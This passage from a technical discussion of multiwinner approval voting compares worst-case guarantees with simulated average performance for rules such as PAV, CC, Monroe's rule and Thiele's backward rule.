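Of the 28 disagreements, 24 involve the geometric rules with p = 1.5 and p = 2, which often beat the first group. How quickly a guarantee falls as seats are added only roughly indicates its value at 20 seats. With 20 seats, the guarantee for p = 1.5 is between 0.17 and 0.45, so it may be higher than PAV's, which is at most 0.40.

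Monroe's rule is a clearer exception, on both total approvals and coverage. It got more approvals than CC on every set, although the two rules have the same guarantee. Its guarantee on coverage is about 1/2, like PAV's, but its observed ratio averaged 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for PAV.

Averages also apply only to the kind of election they were computed from. If none of 10,000 simulated elections falls below some ratio, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 elections from the same model would. That estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of election, such as the one with a party of 40 voters and six parties of ten, where PAV's ratio is 0.55. PAV's guarantee holds for every election with the same number of seats, including that one.

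Thiele's backward rule has high averages but no worst-case guarantee. A town that chose it to elect a mayor because of those averages could elect a candidate with 21 approvals over one with 110, as in the earlier one-seat example.
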